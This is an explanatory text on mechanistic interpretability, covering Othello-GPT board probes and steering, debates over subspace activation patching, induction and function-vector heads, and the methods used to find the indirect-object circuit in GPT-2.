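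To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move, in every layer from the fourth on, until the probe reported the square's new state. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and illegal moves as errors. Errors averaged 2.68 per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that can't occur in any legal game, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially strong evidence because the model could not have learned the right moves for these boards from similar examples.

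### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. The poor results had seemed to show that the model represents the board in a non-linear way. When they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate, while a linear probe for black and white never exceeded 75%.

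A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turns and white on white's turns. If m is 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and t is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, then the disc is black exactly when m × t is positive. This is the same pattern as in the earlier four-point example, so a linear probe for colour fails even if the model represents both m and t linearly. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are the natural categories for predicting legal moves.

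The new probes made the intervention much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction, multiplied by a constant, to the residual stream at each layer. This is steering, and it worked as well as gradient descent:

| Edit | Errors without edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
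| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

When researchers can predict exactly how the output should change, steering is a demanding test of whether the model uses what the probe reads. General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves for a particular altered board. In ordinary text, steering might only make a reply sound more positive, so it's harder to tell whether the direction represents the intended property or something related.

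Even in Othello, the test shows that later computation responds when a researcher pushes the activations along the direction, but not that every prediction depends on that direction. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the predictions. They suggest that if they edit fewer layers, the model may still use information from earlier layers or undo the change.

### Is there one world model?

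Some doubts about Othello-GPT come from Nanda and colleagues' own experiments. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves are often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, which would not be expected if the model always worked out the board before the moves. Board edits still work then, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues therefore propose that the model contains several circuits, some of which find legal moves without the complete board. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might often be enough.

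*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the "mine" and "yours" probe works even on an Othello model with a single layer. Estimating much of the board may therefore take little computation.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested two of Li and colleagues' models by forcing them away from the moves they would have chosen. The model trained on random games continued almost perfectly. The one trained on about 110,000 championship games failed immediately, even though Li and colleagues' non-linear probes had read the board from it with an error of only 9.4%. A model can evidently contain a mostly accurate board and still fail to follow the rules in unfamiliar positions.

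Later evidence is mixed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. The similarity makes it less likely that the board is a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show that the models use it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences that lead a model to make an illegal move, and found them for every training setup it tried. It concluded that what board probes read is mostly independent of the moves the models generate.

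These results are compatible with the board edits, which are still good evidence that the Othello-GPT trained on random games uses a representation of the board. But the results count against the stronger claim that such models generally contain one complete world model that determines all their moves.

### Patching along a single direction

Instead of adding a fixed vector, a researcher can copy the value along one direction from another run. This is a narrower form of activation patching, which usually replaces a component's whole output. If v has length 1 and h and h′ are the activations in the two runs, the patched activation is

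h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can produce exactly the expected output even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes the output

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

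The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant numbers. Patching along v from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch moves part of the difference in the disconnected number into the dormant one, so v only appears to carry the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the smallest GPT-2, with prompts like the one about Mary, John and the milk. The model's answer must depend on whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used gradient descent to search for a direction that would make GPT-2 favour the wrong name when they patched the activation along that direction from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. They searched among the 3,072 neurons of the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) and in the residual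 stream after that layer. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 neuron dimensions are disconnected.

The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
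| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and replacing all the neurons at once slightly helped the right answer. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search still found a direction, and its effect was stronger. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. "Disconnected" is an approximation there, meaning the part that three attention heads can't read.

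In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. In the three-number network, they split the correct direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the correct direction fails the test.

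This number depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, both fail, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. The test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden numbers can swap their roles.

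The main evidence for an illusion in GPT-2 is therefore that patching the whole MLP fails. The patch could also fail because the MLP contains two representations of name position that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect directions like the one they patched to exist in every MLP that lies between two components that pass information to each other. They also found such directions in MLPs with random weights, which suggests that the cancellation comes from high-dimensional geometry rather than from something the model learned.

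Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes about half of the logit difference, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other pair. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

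The two groups agree about where GPT-2 represents name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer in about 70% of cases, while patching the MLP changed it in about 4%. Makelov and colleagues explain that the residual stream is the safer place to look because everything earlier layers have computed at that token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch, whereas signals can bypass an MLP.

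## How do attention heads combine to carry out a computation?

Patching experiments located the order of the prompt's two names in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8, but they don't show how that information got there. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so an explanation has to include which positions a head attends to, what it copies from them, and which later heads use the result.

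Elhage and colleagues showed that one can use a model's weights to work out much of how its attention heads combine. They studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLPs, and left layer normalisation and constant bias terms out of their equations. Their analysis covers only part of a model like GPT-2, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### The two halves of a head

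An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries (Q), keys (K), values (V) and outputs (O). To compute how strongly position i attends to position j, the head multiplies the residual stream at i by Q and the residual stream at j by K, then takes the dot product of the resulting query and key:

score(i, j) = (Q h(i)) · (K h(j)) = h(i)ᵀ QᵀK h(j).

A softmax over all positions up to i turns these scores into the attention weights A(i, j). (Most transformers first divide the scores by the square root of the query's length, which is 8 in GPT-2.) The head then averages the values V h(j) with these weights and multiplies the result by O:

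output(i) = O Σ A(i, j) V h(j) = Σ A(i, j) OV h(j), summed over j ≤ i.

So Q and K affect a head's output only through the product QᵀK, called the QK circuit, and O and V affect it only through the product OV, called the OV circuit. The table gives the matrix shapes for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2.

| Matrix | Shape | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Q, K, V | 64 × 768 | Read from the residual stream |
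| O | 768 × 64 | Writes to the residual stream |
| QᵀK | 768 × 768 | Gives the attention score for a pair of positions |
| OV | 768 × 768 | Turns the vector at the attended position into the head's output |
| E | 768 × 50,000 | Embeds tokens |
| U | 50,000 × 768 | Turns the final vector into logits |

QᵀK and OV each have 589,824 entries, but their rank is at most 64, because each query, key and value has only 64 numbers.

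### Logits as a sum of paths

Suppose a researcher runs an attention-only model once, records every head's attention weights, and runs it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the model only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds, so its logits are a linear function of the tokens.

For a model with one layer, this function is short enough to write out. Let t(j) be a list of 50,000 numbers with a 1 for the token at position j and 0 everywhere else. Then

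logits(i) = UE t(i) + Σ Aₙ(i, j) · UOₙVₙE t(j), summed over all heads n and positions j ≤ i.

The first term is the direct path, which depends only on the current token. The rest of the sum has one term for each head. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting "path expansion" because each term corresponds to one route from the input tokens to the logits.

Each head's UOVE is a matrix of 50,000 × 50,000 entries. For every token the head might attend to, it gives the effect on the logit of every possible next token. A second matrix of the same size, EᵀQᵀKE, gives the attention score between every pair of tokens. (Position also affects the scores, but in these models it enters only the queries and keys.) Each of the 2.5 billion entries in either matrix has a clear meaning, but nobody could keep them all in mind. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding what it means to query a large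 database.

### Skip-trigrams

The large entries in the two matrices often combine into a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens in which the last two are adjacent. In "keep … in mind", the current token "in" attends back to "keep", and this raises the logit for "mind". In one of the models, "Israel" followed later by "K" makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset".

A single head can't treat each skip-trigram separately. Its attention weight depends on the current and earlier tokens, while the effect of attending depends only on the earlier token. If a head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". As an invented example, suppose "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 and "at" does so with weight 0.4. If the OV circuit turns full attention to "keep" into +4 for "mind" and +5 for "bay", the head changes the logits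 as follows:

| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| at | +1.6 | +2.0 |

After "in", the head raises the logit for "bay" more than the logit for "mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights. The full model may still predict correctly, because the direct path can lower the logit for "bay" after "in".

Tom Conerly, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) that two heads can also avoid the error together. In terms of this example, head A always attends to the current token, and promotes "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Head B attends to "keep" if it is present and then adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, head B attends to the current token and cancels what head A added. Together, the two heads promote the right word only if "keep" appears earlier. In models trained on this kind of task,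 however, the heads don't split into these two roles so neatly, and each handles some of the skip-trigrams.

The Alignment Forum post *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* points out a more general complication. Attention weights add up to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to another. Suppose the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. No single earlier letter helps predict what follows Q, and no sum of separate contributions from the earlier letters predicts the last letter correctly in all four texts. This is the same pattern as the four points that no linear probe can classify.

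One layer with two heads can solve this task. If B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the head attends to C or D, promoting T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, and with T and F swapped. In a reply to the post, Olah described this as competition between skip-trigrams and compared it to proteins that block one another from binding. The expansion into paths remains correct for any fixed attention pattern, but looking at each pair of tokens separately isn't enough to predict the pattern.

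### Which heads copy?

Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the matrix UOVE to detect copying without inspecting its billions of entries. If Mv = λv for a matrix M, then v is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of UOVE means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in one model 10 of 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and so appeared to be copying.

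Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

M = [−1, 3; −2, 4],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but attending to the first token changes that token's own logit by −1. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on themselves, so positive eigenvalues show copying on average. Elhage and colleagues consider them strong but not conclusive evidence, and found that they agreed with direct inspection of the weights.

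### Three ways for heads to compose

A head in the second layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote. The later head can use that output in its queries, keys or values. Query and key composition change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what it copies.

Value composition makes two heads act like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If head 1 moves information from position k to position j, and head 2 moves it from j to i, their combined OV matrix is O₂V₂O₁V₁ and their attention pattern is A₂A₁. They tested how much virtual heads contributed in a two-layer model by fixing the attention patterns and removing every path through more than one head. The loss changed little, so they focused on the other two types of composition.

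*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* measures composition from the weights by comparing the Frobenius norm of a matrix product with the norms of its factors. The Frobenius norm ‖M‖ measures the size of a matrix M as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Type | Composition score for head 1 and the later head 2 |
|---|---|
| Query | ‖(Q₂ᵀK₂)ᵀ O₁V₁‖ / (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ ‖O₁V₁‖) |
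| Key | ‖Q₂ᵀK₂ O₁V₁‖ / (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ ‖O₁V₁‖) |
| Value | ‖O₂V₂ O₁V₁‖ / (‖O₂V₂‖ ‖O₁V₁‖) |

The score is zero if the later head reads nothing from the directions in which the earlier head writes. Random matrices also produce some overlap, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the expected score for random matrices of the same shapes.

The original figure showed substantial composition of only one kind in the two-layer model. Several second-layer heads computed their keys from the output of a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token.

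The figure was wrong because of a bug, which Olah later described in a published correction. To save time, the software moved matrices from one end of a product to the other. This leaves the trace (the sum of the diagonal) unchanged, but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected figure still shows strong key composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the second-layer heads use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism Elhage and colleagues proposed is therefore a simplified account of what some of the second-layer heads do.

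### An induction head at work

These second-layer heads are induction heads. Suppose the tokens so far are 7, 3, 9, 7. If the text repeats itself, the next token should be 3.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the 3 now contains both "3" and "after 7".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the last 7. This query matches keys that contain "after 7".
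3. Only the position of the 3 has such a key, so the head attends there.
4. The head's OV circuit reads "3" from this position and raises the logit for 3.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Match with the last 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | no |
| 2 | 3 | after 7 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | after 3 | no |
| 4 | 7 | after 9 | no |

If a match gives a score of 5 and every other score is 0, position 2 receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 98%, of the attention. The mechanism works because the QK circuit uses the mark "after 7" at position 2, while the OV circuit uses the token 3 at the same position.

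The match score comes from the matrix EᵀQ₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁E. The score has to be large when the current token is the same as the token before the attended position, so the matrix should have large diagonal entries, as UO₂V₂E should for copying.

A single ordinary layer can't carry out this computation, because the position of the 3 at first contains no information about the 7 before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that two layers with one head each are enough in a model without MLPs, whose task was to predict a query item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels.

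GPT-2 may also form induction heads in another way, because it adds position vectors to the residual stream. An earlier head can attend from the last 7 to the first 7 and copy its position, 1. The induction head then uses query composition to attend to the next position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2.

### Evidence for the mechanism

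Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The weights also fitted the account, because the induction heads' matching and copying matrices both had strongly positive eigenvalues.

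Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their high key composition, but that choice didn't guarantee the second result. A high composition score means only that one head reads a lot from another, and it can occur without the two matrices pairing each token with itself.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah restated the account in terms of features, after researchers had developed methods for learning features from activations. Any feature X can have a related feature prev(X), which means that X was present at the previous token, and another, say(X), which leads the model to produce X. A previous-token head maps X to prev(X), and a copying head maps X to say(X). An induction head's QK circuit matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, and its OV circuit maps X to say(X).

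This version explains why eigenvalues were a useful shortcut. In small models, embeddings roughly provide the features X, and unembeddings provide the features say(X). A head that maps each X to its own say(X) therefore has a nearly diagonal matrix with positive entries, and so positive eigenvalues. This version also allows for features broader than single tokens and for matches on more than one preceding token. Olah presented it as a developing idea.

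### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in the prompt without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They defined an induction head as a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (which they call prefix matching) and raises that token's logit.

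Induction heads are a small minority of the heads in larger models. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention to the correct token. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), only about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, though some reach 0.98.

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, so a fall of 0.4 nats makes that probability about 1.5 times as high. One-layer models formed no induction heads and had little in-context learning.

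The changes on individual tokens fit this explanation. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" where the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause. Models might learn to compose heads at this stage, for instance, and use the new ability for several mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys:

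new k(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1), with a trained s between 0 and 1 for each head.

This change shifts information by one token, which otherwise requires a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier than before.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The researchers did not run this test on their large models, and they rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as only correlational.

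Some heads in large models met the definition of an induction head on random tokens but also did more abstract things. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words in a translated sentence. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads have a broader role, but they don't show how large that role is.

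### Function-vector heads and few-shot tasks

In-context learning can mean better predictions late in a text, but it often means the narrower ability to do few-shot tasks. In these tasks, the prompt contains several examples, such as countries with their capitals, and the model has to answer for a new country. The answer, for example "Cairo", may not appear in the prompt, in which case the model can't copy it from there.

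*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find these function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts, a form of activation patching, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. Some function-vector heads show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

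Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks more than ablating induction heads did, especially in larger models.

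Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, this time sparing the top heads of the other type. When they removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. This is good evidence that few-shot performance doesn't depend mainly on heads that only do induction, but it doesn't show which mechanism matters in the few heads that do both.

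These findings contradict those of Olsson and colleagues less than they seem to, because the two measures of in-context learning capture different abilities. When in-context learning is measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though less clearly as the models grew. Induction heads can also be essential when a task consists of repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating them reduced two models to chance on synthetic token sequences, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

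Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training. In models with saved checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

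Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training a one-billion-parameter model without counting its loss on any token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. After training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of an ordinarily trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

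On 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 19.5% and 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the model with less copying was more accurate, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed in that model and still mattered for these tasks.

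To check that the effect on copying didn't come from having fewer training tokens, they trained another model while ignoring the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, that model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% when they ignored the copyable tokens. The experiment is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require many induction heads to appear suddenly. It can't rule out that a few weak ones help, because the training didn't eliminate them completely.

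The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how developers build a model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with a looped model, which passes activations through the same block of layers twice, and a grown model, which gained depth during training by duplicating layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement from early to late tokens. But removing many induction heads hurt the looped and grown models more than the ordinary one on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that had formed before the first duplication.

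## How is a circuit found in a trained model?

Elhage and colleagues could read much of the induction mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model. But GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and researchers can't tell from its weights alone which of them matter for a given prompt. They therefore usually start with a single behaviour and search for the components that produce it.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how the smallest GPT-2 identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should predict "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the correct name a higher probability than the subject's name 99.3% of the time.

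Studies of this kind tend to follow the same order, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out in similar terms:

1. Choose a narrow behaviour, prompts that produce it, contrasting prompts that don't, and a number that measures it.
2. Decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLPs, and find the parts that affect the number.
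3. Trace the connections between these parts.
4. Propose what each part does, and test the proposal with further interventions or new prompts.

### The contrasting prompt and the metric

Comparing two prompts can reveal only components that respond to the difference between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to alter prompts like the one about Mary and John. Some appear here, with only the names written out.

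| Names in the prompt | Answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Mary | (original) |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | none | Whether a name is repeated |

None of these alterations would reveal how the model recognises that the next word should be a name, because that stays the same.

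The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit for " Mary" minus the logit for " John". A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change it. Unlike probability, the logit difference is also nearly a sum of the components' contributions. If only two answers are possible, adding 2 to the correct answer's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but only from 99% to 99.9%. Accuracy is coarser still, since it changes only when a contribution changes which answer has the higher logit.

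The logit difference can also mislead. On the contrasting prompt, the model gives the wrong name a much higher logit than the right one, so almost any damage to the model lowers the wrong name's logit, which can look like a partial recovery of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The logit lens needs only the activations from one ordinary run of the model. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to it, skipping the remaining layers. Doing this after every layer shows roughly at which layer the right answer starts to score higher than the others.

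Direct logit attribution splits the final score among the components. If v is what a head writes at the last position, and u(Mary) and u(John) are the unembedding vectors of the two names, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

v · (u(Mary) − u(John)).

The logit lens gives the running total of these contributions if the scaling factor of the layer normalisation is held fixed. Suppose everything up to layer 8 contributes 0.2, layer 9 adds 2.5, layer 10 adds 1.5 and layer 11 subtracts 0.7. The lens then gives 0.2 after layer 8, 2.7 after layer 9, 4.2 after layer 10 and 3.5 after layer 11.

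Neither method detects indirect effects, such as those of a head that works at the second "John" and passes its output to later heads. Direct attribution can still shorten the list of candidates, and it takes little compute. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used it in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* to choose 192 of the 384 heads in the model Pythia-410M, then selected up to 12 of these by intervention. They were studying how the number of times each of two symbols appears in a prompt shifts the model's preference between two answers. Ablating the selected heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the shift, depending on the order of the symbols.

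### Patching in two directions

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The original prompt is called clean and the contrasting one corrupted. Copying from clean to corrupted, called denoising, tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from corrupted to clean, called noising, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the right answer.

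For the first direction, one can express the result as the share of the logit difference that the patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the clean run has a logit difference of 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 1.5, the recovery is 4.5/6, or 75%.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares a clean prompt in which John gives Mary a bag with a corrupted one in which Mary gives it to John. The prompts differ only in the second mention of a name. Nanda ran the model on the corrupted prompt and replaced the residual stream at one layer and position at a time with its value from the clean run. This recovered the clean answer only at the changed name in early layers and only at the last token in late layers. The change happened in layers 7 and 8, so something in those layers moves the decisive information from the name to the end of the prompt.

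This result doesn't show what information the heads in those layers move. It might be the subject's name, which later heads then exclude, or the conclusion that John is a repeated name. Single prompts are also noisy. In Nanda's example, a fixed bias favoured " John" by about 1, a third of the total logit difference, because John is the more common name. Swapping the names and averaging the results cancels this bias.

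Patching in the two directions can give different results about which components matter. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model gives the right answer when its output is 1. The table shows the output after patching A alone.

| Patch | Output is A AND B | Output is A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 0, still wrong | 1, restored |
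| Corrupt A in the clean run | 0, broken | 1, unaffected |

A researcher who only restored activations would miss both A and B in an AND, because each is necessary but not sufficient. One who only corrupted activations would miss both in an OR, because each is sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that transformers contain both patterns. A head that depends on both another head's output and something else behaves like an AND, and two heads that can replace each other behave like an OR.

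Restoring a late component alone can also recover the answer, because its clean output was computed from clean versions of everything before it. Restoring that component is therefore sufficient for this prompt, but that doesn't make the earlier components unnecessary.

### Zero, mean or another input?

Ablation is the other common way to test whether a component is necessary, and its result depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a head writes 9 for one name and 11 for another, and a later layer subtracts 10 and uses the remainder. There are three common replacements:

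- Zero ablation writes 0, so the later layer receives −10, far outside its normal range. The damage may have little to do with names.
- Mean ablation writes 10, so the later layer receives 0. This removes the information about the name, though the head never actually produces a 10.
- Resampled ablation writes the 9 or 11 from another input, a value that the later layer is used to. This is the same as patching from a corrupted run.

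Zero ablation gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, so they replaced activations with their means instead. A mean preserves whatever is constant across the texts used to calculate it. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, so a mean over those sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. They therefore calculated the means on sentences with three different names, separately for each template so that the grammar stayed the same.

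Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching from a well-chosen corrupted prompt, because it changes some information while controlling for the rest. This method requires a suitable second prompt. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, where preference data already contain suitable pairs. The library uses the answer people preferred as the clean input and the answer they rejected as the corrupted one. It offers zero ablation for cases without such a pair.

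### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything that later components read from it. If head A affects the answer and a later head B reads A's output, ordinary patching cannot show whether A acts only through B or also directly. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes what one component receives from another and leaves the other routes alone. To test the path from head A to head B, a researcher takes the following steps:

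1. Run the clean and the corrupted prompt and record all head outputs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A's output from the corrupted run. Hold every other head at its clean output, so that A's change can't travel through them, but let the MLPs recompute. Record the query, key or value that B would compute.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give B the recorded query, key or value, and let everything after B respond normally. Measure the change in the logit difference.

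The receiver can also be the final residual stream. The result then measures how A affects the answer without going through any other head. Unlike direct logit attribution, this measurement includes effects through later MLPs.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found 26 heads of seven kinds. The table follows the order in which information moves through "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

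| Kind of head | Number | Works at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Marks the name as repeated, and where |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Also marks the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | Turns name movers away from "John" |
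| Name-mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit for " Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for " Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | "to" | names | Mostly act if name movers are missing |

The heads thus find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had large effects in favor of the correct name (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0). On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on that name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

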